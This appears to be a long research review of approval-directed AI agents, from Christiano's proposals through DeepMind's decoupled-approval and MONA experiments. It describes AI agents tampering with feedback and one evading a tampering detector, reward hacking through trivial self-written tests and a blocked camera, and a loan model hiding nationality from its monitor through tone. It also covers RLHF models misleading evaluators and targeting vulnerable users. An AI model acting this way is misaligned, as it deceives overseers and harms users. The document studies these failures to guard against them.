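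For this reason, Christiano wrote that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. His decisions can even be worse than those either would make alone. Suppose Hugh's favorite chess move is the best one 80% of the time, and Arthur correctly predicts Hugh's favorite 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in only 64% of positions.

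Christiano gave several reasons why Hugh might still want such an agent. One Hugh can oversee many Arthurs while he relaxes. The Hugh whose judgment Arthur predicts can spend hours on a decision that Arthur must make in a second, and can have computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Hugh can also judge much smaller steps. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to examine instead of rating the moves. If he can think in depth about each of billions of small choices, the system as a whole can be much smarter than he is, even though his judgment limits each choice.

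The loss of performance could still be serious, since Hugh would probably have rejected AlphaGo's Move 37 without a lot of help. Data may also be a problem, because there are many more records of what leads to what than of what a particular person approves of. Christiano regarded this as a typical AI problem and was cautiously optimistic that approval-directed agents could be about as useful as goal-directed ones. In 2025 David Lindner described to Filan a later version of the idea, which combines a reward for an action's immediate result with approval of its long-term prospects.

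### Learning approval from examples

To explain how someone might program Arthur, Christiano assumed a black box that does the difficult thinking. In the easiest case, the box answers questions in ordinary language. For each action, Arthur asks it what rating from 0 to 1 Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. In the hardest case, the box accepts only exact mathematical statements, so someone has to define Hugh's considered approval as a computation. Christiano had tried to write such definitions and was hesitant about them.

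He was also uneasy about a box that can only learn from examples. In this version Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of two sequences. One is observation[T], what its sensors report at step T, and the other is approval[T](*a*), the rating of action *a* at that step. The procedure then repeats:

1. Arthur takes the action *a* with the highest expected approval[T](*a*).
2. T increases by one, and Arthur records the next observation.
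3. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any time, and Arthur updates its model.

Hugh can also rate actions that Arthur did not take. For example, the morning after Arthur left the pans, Hugh might enter 0.8 for leaving them and 0.3 for washing them.

Christiano contrasted Arthur with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes the reward it receives. AIXI has a reason to influence whoever supplies its rewards, but Christiano wrote that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgments. One reader doubted this because Arthur seemed to him like a version of AIXI that maximizes only its next reward, and such an agent would still exploit a flaw in human psychology if it could do so with one action.

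In reply, Christiano considered a choice between doing nothing and hacking Hugh, which would change how he rates things. The following ratings are invented:

| | Hugh's rating | Hacked Hugh's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hack | 0.1 | 1 |

The shortsighted AIXI compares the 0.8 it would get from Hugh for doing nothing with the 1 it would get from the hacked Hugh for hacking, and hacks. Arthur first estimates the probability *h* that a hack will happen, and holds it fixed while comparing the two actions:

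do nothing = 0.8 × (1 − *h*) + 0 × *h*

hack = 0.1 × (1 − *h*) + 1 × *h*

Hacking has the higher expected rating only when *h* is above about 0.41. Arthur therefore hacks if it thinks a hack is likely enough and does nothing otherwise, and either way it confirms its own expectation. Christiano accepted that such a belief could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, so his reply shows only that Arthur won't necessarily manipulate Hugh. He put more trust in two precautions. Designers could make each action too small to contain a whole attack, and they could define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened. Under the second precaution, an unhacked Hugh would rate both actions, and Arthur would compare 0.8 with 0.1.

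Even so, Christiano said he would not want to use the version that learns from examples when the stakes are high.

### The bridge

Hugh can also cause an accident by giving ratings that seem sensible. In *Approval directed agents*, Arthur is considering whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose the alternative is a detour, and Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other. The expected ratings are:

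crossing = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

detour = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Arthur drives across because crossing is the action most likely to be best, and the ratings are no lower for a fatal fall than for a wasted hour.

Now suppose Hugh rates the detour *d* when the bridge is safe and leaves the other ratings unchanged. The detour's expected rating becomes 0.99*d* + 0.01, which exceeds 0.99 only if *d* is above 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.99. So Arthur still crosses even if Hugh rates an unnecessary detour 0.9.

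Christiano suggested that Hugh could scale his ratings to how good or bad each result would be, with a very bad rating for crossing a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for excessive caution. Suppose the detour takes an hour, and a collapse would kill a driver with 400,000 hours left to live. If a safe crossing gets 1 and a collapse gets 0, the detour should get 1 − 1/400,000, or 0.9999975, and Arthur takes it. If the vehicle is an empty cart that would take 20 hours to replace, the detour should get only 0.95, and Arthur crosses. LookOut made the same kind of calculation before it opened a calendar.

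But a person rating actions from 0 to 1 is unlikely to distinguish 0.99 from 0.9999975, and in this example that difference determines whether Arthur risks the driver's life. Hugh could avoid such fine distinctions by judging the decision on what Arthur knew at the time. He would rate the detour 1 even if he knew that the bridge was sound, and would rate crossing highly only if Arthur had also known it was safe. To do this, Hugh needs to know what Arthur believed and why. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both methods.

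### What stays fixed

Christiano considered avoiding "lock-in", a design decision that nobody can later undo, an important advantage of approval-directed agents. A machine with the wrong goal might never correct the mistake, but Arthur can change its reasoning, decision rule and even overseer if Hugh would approve. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano added that designers do not have to settle in advance how a rational agent should make decisions, or whether a single number can represent human values. If one of the AI's provisional answers led to a repugnant recommendation, the overseer would reject it.

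However, the definition of Hugh's approval stays fixed until Arthur predicts approval for changing it. Arthur would probably still predict approval for fixing a slightly wrong definition, but may not if the definition is badly wrong. One reader also worried that a manipulator might persuade Hugh to hand over his position, and wanted a large warning sign against changing the overseer. Hugh can easily correct Arthur, so he can also easily make it worse. Christiano accepted that Arthur is only as stable as its overseer.

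Arthur has an advantage over the robot in the off-switch game, which stops asking once it is confident enough. If Hugh would give 0.9 to asking before throwing out food and 0.2 to throwing it out without asking, Arthur asks even when it is certain that nobody wants the leftovers. Christiano advised Hugh to rate consultation highly in some high-stakes cases even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur will also ask when it only thinks it knows. Arthur also shuts down if Hugh would rate shutting down highest, even if it believes it could do more good by staying on.

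This deals with misplaced confidence about the leftovers, but Arthur could be just as wrong about Hugh's ratings.

### How gracefully it fails

Christiano expected that small mistakes in specifying approval would do little damage. If Hugh feels apathetic and evaluates actions superficially, Arthur will work halfheartedly and people will soon notice, whereas a machine pursuing the wrong goal would have a reason to conceal the problem. In an essay on Arbital about agents that act on their users' short-term preferences, he wrote that the right behavior is surrounded by a "massive crater" of behaviors that are good enough. Even an AI with a vague understanding of people can predict that they don't want it to kill them and would like it to ask what to do. He thought such behavior would eventually lead to the right place.

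Some small mistakes fall outside the crater. If a programmer makes a sign error like the one in Carey's example, so that high ratings count as low ones, Arthur will take the action Hugh would like least. People would notice quickly, but this helps only if they can recover from Arthur's first few actions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the optimism about robustness. As Christiano relayed the objection, an AI might conclude from people's behavior that they approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, get the utility function slightly wrong, and kill its users because doing so maximizes that function. Christiano found this unconvincing because, to a human, it looks like a comically bad prediction of what people would approve of. He granted that it might look bad to us only because we are humans predicting humans.

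Carey, commenting on the same essay, was more concerned about how the agent searches. Actions close to the ones people normally take may well be good enough, but an agent that looks for the highest possible score can end up far from them.

Suppose Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings well, except that one action in 100,000 is terrible and Arthur expects Hugh to love it. If Arthur chooses among ten actions, there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that they include such an action. If it searches through ten million, they include about a hundred, and Arthur will almost certainly choose one, even though its predictions are just as accurate as before. An agent with more computing power could therefore be more dangerous unless its predictions improve as its search gets wider. This supports Carey's point and Christiano's preference for choices between a few small actions.

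Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more generally about how much to leave to learning. In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano imagined a user telling an AI to paint all the cars pink. The AI would take this as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of, and would learn to avoid plans with huge side effects because people reject them. Yudkowsky expected some of these problems to need direct solutions. Christiano considered it an empirical question which problems learning could handle. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could test who was right before the critical stage, since a toy system might appear to learn a concept perfectly just because its test problems resemble its training problems.

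### An overseer who grows with the agent

If Hugh's ability limits Arthur's, an agent far more capable than any human needs an overseer more capable than Hugh. Christiano proposed improving the agent and the overseer gradually. Arthur could advise Hugh while he judges a more powerful agent, or could oversee that agent itself. This would avoid the need to start by defining an overseer wise enough to evaluate the whole future, which indirect normativity seems to require.

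Christiano expected this process to reach the right result if early overseers approved of handing over to more powerful ones and could recognize an appropriate improvement. He also thought the overseer could be somewhat less capable than the agent. It would be fine, for instance, if a person needed a few days to understand a decision the AI made in a few seconds.

An overseer may find it hard to recognize an improvement, though. Suppose Hugh has two candidate assistants for reviewing the chemical plant's drawings. One finds real faults but explains them badly, and the other writes clear, reassuring reports. If Hugh can't check the drawings, he may choose the second and become a worse overseer while believing he has improved. Small steps make this less likely because Hugh has less to check each time, but the problem remains if he can't check the first step.

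Hugh's values could also change while he thinks. Christiano noted that if he himself thought for a very long time, he might come to care less about the real world or become convinced he was living in a simulation. So he preferred to define approval by what a person would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions.

### Goals on the inside

An agent that predicts approval may still pursue goals while making the predictions. Arthur might perform a calculation because it would help predict Hugh's rating, and might later look for more computing power for the same reason. Christiano proposed making these internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur would perform the calculation because Hugh would approve of that step.

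He claimed that this arrangement would also help when Hugh misjudges an action. Hugh may rate an action highly because he misunderstands it, and an agent that simply maximized his ratings might search for such actions. If Hugh also judges the search, he can disapprove when the agent looks for his mistakes. One reader objected that this seemed to move the errors in Hugh's ratings down a level rather than avoid them. The objection is partly right, because Hugh can misjudge a step of reasoning just as he can misjudge an action. But a single step is often easier to check than a finished plan, so Hugh may make fewer mistakes.

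The regress has to end somewhere, because predicting Hugh's approval itself takes computation. Christiano answered that at the lowest level, a program moves data because that is its next instruction. A goal-directed program also ends in ordinary instructions that nobody chose separately for each occasion. Still, he thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without internal goals.

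In *Abstract approval-direction* he defined V(*a*) as how good the operator would consider action *a* upon reflection, and compared two ways to organize the agent's thinking. Each internal decision could aim to raise V for the system's final action, or it could have its own function V*ᵢ* for what people think of that kind of decision. He preferred separate functions, but did not consider the other method very dangerous, because a harmful final action would still get a low score. This defense assumes that the agent knows the action is harmful and that the agent does not affect the world while it is still thinking.

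### Search without looking inside

In 2014 Christiano thought some ways of building AI would probably rule out approval-directed agents. One was black-box search, which tries many programs and keeps those that behave well, regardless of how they work inside. This gives designers little control over the chosen program's goals. The program may earn high approval in every test and do something else later, just as evolution selected people for reproductive fitness without making them reliably pursue it.

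In a note added later to the essay, Christiano wrote that he no longer agreed with this. He now thought people could probably make approval-directed agents with a powerful black-box search, or with gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. His main priority had become handling this case or understanding exactly what prevented it. He also believed that his approach could target systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, which he said were most similar to the version he had been uneasy about, the one that learns from examples.

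The retraction made the proposal applicable to neural networks but left unresolved the original worry that a program might do well only in tests. Neural networks also make internal approval harder, since people can't easily judge reasoning steps they can't read.

### The wrong overseer, and the wrong description

Arthur may also predict the ratings of someone other than Hugh. Christiano pointed out that any rational overseer mistakenly put in Hugh's place would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, since otherwise Hugh would fix the error. Arthur would then have a reason to deceive Hugh. Christiano did not think this was a big problem in general, because a failed attempt to describe Hugh is unlikely to describe another intelligent person by accident.

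He considered the version that learns from examples more vulnerable, because people other than Hugh might enter ratings. Suppose a thief wants Arthur to unlock the back door, and would give that action a rating of 1 if he could get to the terminal Hugh uses. If Arthur expects the thief to get there, it may unlock the door, and the thief may then reach the terminal through that door.

When real people supply the ratings, the agent has an incentive to influence them, even if they are the right overseers. Christiano wrote in 2015 that in an approval-directed system this incentive operates only when the system shows an action to a human, but that merely viewing the action might distort the human's judgment. One reader of the 2014 essay imagined a simulated Hugh who reads a description of every possible plan and turns a dial to show his approval. In this scenario, a search over all the plans would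 find one whose description brainwashes him. Someone replied that an agent that chooses individual actions would not find such a plan, though it might still find a single action that leads Hugh to approve. Christiano reported that some safety researchers considered the problem of manipulative descriptions a deal-breaker.

### Asking at random

Even if Arthur needs only predictions, Hugh must still give some real ratings for it to learn from. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes Christiano's proposal for collecting them. Whenever the system needs feedback, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%. If the coin comes up heads, the system consults a human, who may take hours and answer long after the system has acted. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would say if the coin came up heads. A fleet of household robots that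 together made a million decisions a day would need about ten human answers a day.

This avoids most of the burden that Horvitz tried to measure in LookOut, because people answer few questions and nobody has to wait for their answers. Christiano suggested that one person might oversee a warehouse with thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions each day. He kept the probability of review above zero so that the overseer stays in practice and the system gets training data. A weak system might need to ask much more often, but many similar machines could share the answers.

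Christiano later compared this "counterfactual oversight" with ordinary machine learning in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers usually collect and label examples, train a system and then release it. The examples may become outdated or contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Under counterfactual oversight, people label a random sample of the decisions the system is making now. Since the system can't tell in advance which decisions they will check, it can't behave well only on those.

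This is the closest Christiano's writing on approval from this period comes to Shah's argument for continuing feedback. Crayons stopped learning when the designer exported the classifier, but Arthur keeps receiving new ratings as long as it operates. If the family has a baby and starts to mind the noise, the next random question can reveal the change, and a good predictor may anticipate it.

Random checks reliably measure average behavior, but they can easily miss a rare disaster. If the fleet makes one terrible decision a day, random checks will catch one about every 274 years. People would need a better way to find such a decision before a robot carries it out.

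In a 2019 post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai pointed out that counterfactual oversight was the "counterfactual oracle" idea applied to imitating humans. The different names made the connection hard to find.

### A program that challenges proposals

In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano described an approval-directed system that he said people could literally program at the time, though he did not expect it to perform well. It uses two learning programs, A and B:

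1. The system asks A for an action and usually carries it out at once.
2. Occasionally it asks B whether to challenge the action first. If B does not, the system carries it out and B gets a score of 0.
3. If B challenges the action, a human operator examines it with help from other approval-directed agents. She gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal, and B a score of +1 or −1 for the challenge.
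4. The system drops the proposal and asks A for a new one.

The agents that help the operator work in the same way, except that they always give B an opportunity to challenge.

B gains from a challenge only if the operator is more than 50% likely to find it appropriate. This brings back the problem of the bridge. Suppose A's plan for the chemical plant has a 10% chance of releasing poison. If the operator rewards B only when the plan really would have released poison, B will not challenge the plan. She has to reward B for challenging an unreasonable risk, even when the plan turns out to be safe.

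Christiano said the scheme rests on three hopes. The first, "explicability," is that A can explain its proposals nearly as well as it makes them. The second, "efficacy," is that the operator and her assistants can judge the explanations as well as they could if she were as smart as the assistants. The third, "soundness," is that A can't learn to make bad proposals that withstand criticism or corrupt the judgment of anyone who looks at them. For the chemical plant, A would have to show why its drawings are safe in a way that distinguishes them from drawings that only look safe.

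These conditions are demanding. Christiano admitted that many AI systems could not explain their behavior in even the weakest sense. For example, a program that learns to fly a drone by trial and error may be unable to explain why it adjusted a particular motor. As far as he knew, nobody had studied how people use one generation of a system to understand the next.

Christiano had also dropped a safeguard from an earlier version, which used "watchdogs", less intelligent programs that filtered what A and B told the operator. He removed them after realizing that A and B might communicate with a watchdog through the messages it was supposed to filter, so its limited intelligence guaranteed nothing. He called this a possible "bad omen of surprises to come".

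### TAMER's signal and Hugh's verdict

Arthur follows almost the same rule as TAMER. Neither chooses actions to gain more approval later, so neither would walk in circles to earn praise. Both rely on the person to consider an action's consequences.

But TAMER learns to predict the signal that a trainer would give within about a second of seeing an action, while Arthur predicts the verdict that Hugh would reach after hours of thought, perhaps with assistants. A hurried trainer might praise every step on the dog's path equally, but Hugh can compare the steps, notice that one leads to the door and another away from it, and rate them accordingly. He can also rate steps that the dog did not take. His ratings might still depend on what he has come to expect from the agent, as the ratings did in the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, but he would have time to notice this.

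The considered verdict is harder to obtain because nobody can give thousands of verdicts that each take several hours. Arthur therefore has to infer most of them from other evidence. In 2014 Christiano argued that this could work but had not tested it in an experiment.

One commenter on *recent ai safety work*, a LessWrong post in which Christiano introduced his essays, suggested starting with something simpler. An ordinary statistical model would be trained to predict approval from a large database of actions that people had approved or disapproved of. People could use such predictions long before an AI acted on them.

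Christiano did not mention TAMER or use the terms "interactive machine learning" or "active learning" in the 2014 essay or the follow-ups discussed here, but he described something very close to active learning. He had recently written a function that chose between two methods for a step in an optimization. He observed that instead of writing a rule, he could have labeled some examples with the method he would choose and trained a model to predict his answer. The model could then decide when to use each method and when to "ask me for more training data".

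Counterfactual oversight, by contrast, selects questions at random. A model that selects its own questions will never check the answers it is wrongly confident about. Random selection eventually finds these mistakes if the mistakes are common enough.

In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues made an explicit connection to active learning in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, citing a survey of the field by Settles. They wanted AI systems to recognize when their training data left a question open and to ask a person about it. Their example was a program that seemed to distinguish American from Soviet tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. An active learner might ask someone to label an American tank in sunshine and so discover its mistake. However, they warned that existing methods relied on assumptions far too strong for general use, such as that the system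 would always encounter the same kinds of cases. They credited conversations with Christiano with inspiring some of the topics in their agenda but didn't say which ones.

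## Experiments on approval-directed training

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) tested whether an agent trained on approval would tamper with its feedback. They built on Christiano's 2014 essay and assumed that an agent can influence every channel through which people tell it what they want. In one of their examples, a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction might learn to make her easier to satisfy.

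Suppose the kitchen robot reads Hugh's ratings from a screen on the wall. Hugh would give 0.8 to washing the pans and 0.1 to hitting the screen, but each hit adds 5 to the displayed rating. If the robot learns from the displayed rating of its latest action, washing the pans earns 0.8 and hitting the screen earns 5.1. Making the robot shortsighted doesn't remove this incentive, because the inflated rating appears immediately.

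Decoupled approval separates the action from the question:

1. The robot picks an action *a* at random according to its policy, and independently picks a second action *k*, the query, in the same way.
2. It carries out *a*.
3. Hugh rates *k*, and the robot reads the rating, which *a* may have corrupted.
4. The robot adjusts its policy, using the observed rating as feedback on *k*.

The update has the same form as COACH's, except that the feedback concerns an action the robot may not have taken.

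If the robot hits the screen half the time, the displayed ratings are 2.5 too high on average, whichever action Hugh is rating. The average displayed rating is then 3.3 for washing and 2.6 for hitting the screen. Washing is still rated 0.7 higher, the same difference as on an undamaged screen. Since the probabilities of the two actions add up to one, only this difference affects the policy, and the robot learns to wash. Uesato and colleagues proved that the average update is correct whenever tampering shifts the ratings of all actions equally.

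They considered this assumption too strong for many real settings. The hacked Hugh from Christiano's discussion, for example, violates it because he rates hacking far higher than the real Hugh does, and doing nothing far lower. If an agent hacks with probability *h*, its queries receive the same average ratings that Arthur compared, so training favors hacking only when *h* is above the same threshold of 0.41. But here *h* is how often the agent currently hacks, not a belief about whether it will, so training would stop an agent that seldom hacks from hacking at all. Uesato and colleagues suspected that their guarantee would still hold if such actions were rare enough, but did not prove it.

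### Tampering in REALab

The researchers ran their experiments in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which feedback is a physical object. The distance between two blocks encodes each rating, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. In the main task, each small apple the agent collected was worth 1. The agent could also stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple, which was worth 10 and ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

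| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the blocks cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval results come from a policy-gradient algorithm. With Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

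Most of the improvement came from the agent's shortsightedness. The agent trained on approval of its own actions threw a block if it came across one on the way to the apples, but did not go looking for one. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. With the policy-gradient algorithm, decoupling reduced the tampering rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from the blocks.

The detector, a neural network trained to recognize tampering, had worked well on an agent that was not trying to avoid detection. An agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

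In these experiments, a network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval instead of a person. It did so over roughly 100 million steps, giving the agents accurate judgments in quantities no human could provide. *REALab* (2020) also acknowledges that the blocks were less involved in the tasks than people are in real ones, which makes tampering less likely in the simulation.

### Foresight from the overseer

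Google DeepMind published a larger test in January 2025, with Shah as senior author. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) described a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the later version of Christiano's idea that Lindner, a co-author, explained to Filan. The paper credits the 2014 essay with a similar conceptual target. It also cites Knox and Stone, and MacGlashan and colleagues, on the foresight in human feedback, and Knox reviewed a draft of it.

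MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. An early step might, for instance, make a later evaluation unreliable. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such plans because it credits each action with everything that follows:

credit for an action = reward now + all later rewards

(A discount factor may reduce the later rewards.) MONA instead uses

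credit for an action = reward now + approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. Later rewards still train the actions that earned them, but not earlier actions.

The agent can still carry out long plans, because the overseer approves of sensible first steps. It learns to prepare for the future only in ways the overseer can recognize as useful. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval equals the value of letting an expert finish the task, an agent that optimizes perfectly does at least as well as the expert. The agent can improve on the expert's choice at each step, whereas a perfect imitator can only match the expert.

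### Tests, loans and a camera

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

Suppose the agent can write ten varied tests or repeat one easy test ten times. Both sets are correct, so each earns the full grade, worth 0.1. The program then passes 70% of the varied tests or all of the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the varied tests with 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and the easy ones with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. MONA credits both with 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by writing easier tests.

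The ordinary agent learned to cheat. After about 500 training steps, it answered a problem about sorting a list by writing the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it repeated one test and had the program return a constant. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The ordinary agent scored higher on the tests it had written, but the MONA agent scored higher on separate tests that neither had seen.

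The second environment concerned loans. The model first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any reference to it. The model then accepted or rejected the loan from its summary alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the best possible average without using nationality is

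0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

MONA reached roughly this score, and ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it. The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 and spending $61,113, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. The monitor detected almost none of this signalling. Swapping nationalities sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score but left the MONA agent's unchanged, which confirms that only the ordinary agent was using nationality.

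The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, at which point the camera would end the episode. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. Each box added 1 to the agent's reward and each step subtracted 0.01. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so pushing in a second box always raised the total reward.

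*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the final rates from data the researchers had released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always cheated and used MONA to train it to stop, so the method must do more than keep an agent from discovering how to cheat.

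These are strong results because both kinds of agent received the same feedback, and the overseer never had to detect the cheating. But the researchers designed the environments to reward cheating, and in the programming task they told the model that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They also ran an auction experiment, expecting ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents tried collusion but did not settle on it, so they could not test whether MONA helps.

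### When the overseer sees the result

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a different source of approval in the loan task. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, had that copy make the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The agent was as shortsighted as before, but it again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the fixed model responded to that tone.

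This is a problem for the part of Christiano's 2014 proposal that allowed Hugh the benefit of hindsight. In the loan task, the result looked excellent but the way the agent achieved it was bad, so hindsight could mislead Hugh even if he can tell good results from bad ones. Of Christiano's two suggestions for the bridge, the experiment favors judging a decision by what Arthur knew at the time over rating it by how things turned out.

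Help from others can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues considered an overseer who asks a prediction market how well a summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high. Christiano wanted Hugh to have assistants, but an assistant that predicts success without explaining it could lead Hugh to approve the agent's trick without noticing it.

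In the safest arrangement they described, the overseer approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. This is also the most restrictive arrangement, because she has to know how to finish the task. They expected that it would often be better for her to judge how useful the action is if the agent carries on from there, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, she could let the agent finish, observe the reward and pass it back as approval, which would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

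### The price, and an attempt to learn approval

Agents trained with MONA almost always get less of the measured reward than agents trained the ordinary way. In the loan task, the MONA agent got 0.4 out of a possible 1, but the rest of the reward would have come from unfair discrimination, so losing it was an improvement. When the reward is accurate, as in Go, MONA would exclude excellent moves along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues thought AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. In 2025 they advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time, and proposed MONA for much more capable systems whose plans people could not check.

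A longer horizon can recover some performance. Agents in the grid that took several future steps into account tended to complete the task more often, but they were also more likely to find the trick with the camera. If the trick required more boxes, and therefore more steps, the agent could safely look further ahead. Designers of a real system would have to guess how long the shortest dangerous plan is.

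The approval in the grid came from an ideal policy that could already do the task. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that a step was part of intended behavior, another the probability that it was part of cheating, and the difference served as approval. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of episodes.

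The agent's average true return was −0.363. An agent that went all 50 steps without moving a box into the hole would get −0.5, so this one probably failed at the task most of the time. Heath noted that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The run used only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations ran only once. Longer training might have made the agent competent, or taught it to cheat. The experiment therefore shows how much MONA's success depended on good approval, but not yet whether learned approval is safe.

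### Approval that can be won in one step

MONA cannot prevent cheating that increases reward within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could have written a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommended making steps small enough to evaluate accurately, much as Christiano had recommended small actions. They also showed formally that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by convincing a human rater that the action will turn out well.

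Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this problem with models that answered questions and wrote programs. They compared an imperfect training reward with one that depended only on whether the answer was correct or the program passed its tests. The second reward produced more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. It did not train models to explain themselves, so evaluators often said they were unsure about correct answers. Wen and colleagues concluded that the imperfect reward had taught models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators of wrong answers.

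Each reward in this study was for one complete answer, so MONA had no later rewards to block. The result is therefore directly relevant to approval-directed agents, whose actions are also judged one at a time. It is weaker evidence about Arthur, who is supposed to predict a verdict reached over several hours with assistants, but it shows what happens when designers substitute a judgment that is easier to obtain. It also supports Christiano's concern about explicability, since a system that is right but cannot explain why may get less approval than one that is wrong but persuasive.

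The judge may also be the person the system is talking to. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on the equivalent of a thumbs-up from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

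A small example shows why targeting pays. Suppose users give an honest reply 0.6, while a manipulative one gets 1 from a vulnerable user and 0 from the rest. Manipulating everyone earns an average of 0.02, but manipulating only the vulnerable earns

0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.608

which is slightly more than honesty. An overseer who checked conversations at random would need to read 114 of them for a 90% chance of seeing even one with a vulnerable user, and would then have to recognize the manipulation.

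This feedback was immediate and came from the people the model could influence, so training on it tests the situation Christiano worried about, not the considered approval he proposed. Rewarding each reply separately would remove the model's incentive to prepare a user over several turns for a later thumbs-up, but the model would still have an incentive to win immediate approval with a manipulative reply.

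OpenAI had a related problem with a released product. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, *30th April 2025*, 2025).

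This was a product release with no comparison group, so we cannot tell how much of the behavior the feedback caused. If OpenAI's explanation is right, users judged replies immediately and without looking ahead, whereas MONA makes the learner shortsighted but relies on a judge who looks ahead. A user might give a thumbs-up to a reply that encourages her to quit her job that night, while Hugh, with a few hours to think, would consider how she will pay the rent. The episode is therefore evidence against using quick reactions in place of considered approval, but it provides little evidence about approval itself.

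As a possible remedy, Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people see the simulated consequences of a reply before they rate it. Farquhar and colleagues objected that outcome-based feedback can bring back multi-step reward hacking, as it did in the loan task. They preferred to have overseers keep predicting outcomes and to improve those predictions by other means, such as AI assistance. The choice depends on whether an overseer's poor foresight is harder to fix than an agent's ability to produce results that look good.

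### How gracefully the agents failed

Christiano expected mistakes in specifying approval to make an agent halfhearted, and thought people would soon notice. Heath's agent fits this prediction, since poor approval apparently left it unable to do much. The original grid experiments give some further support. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, and even when the errors were large, they could find a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating.

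But very inaccurate approval led to more cheating than no approval. Random errors can give a bad position high approval, and an agent that seeks high approval may move toward it. Carey saw this danger in searching widely for high approval.

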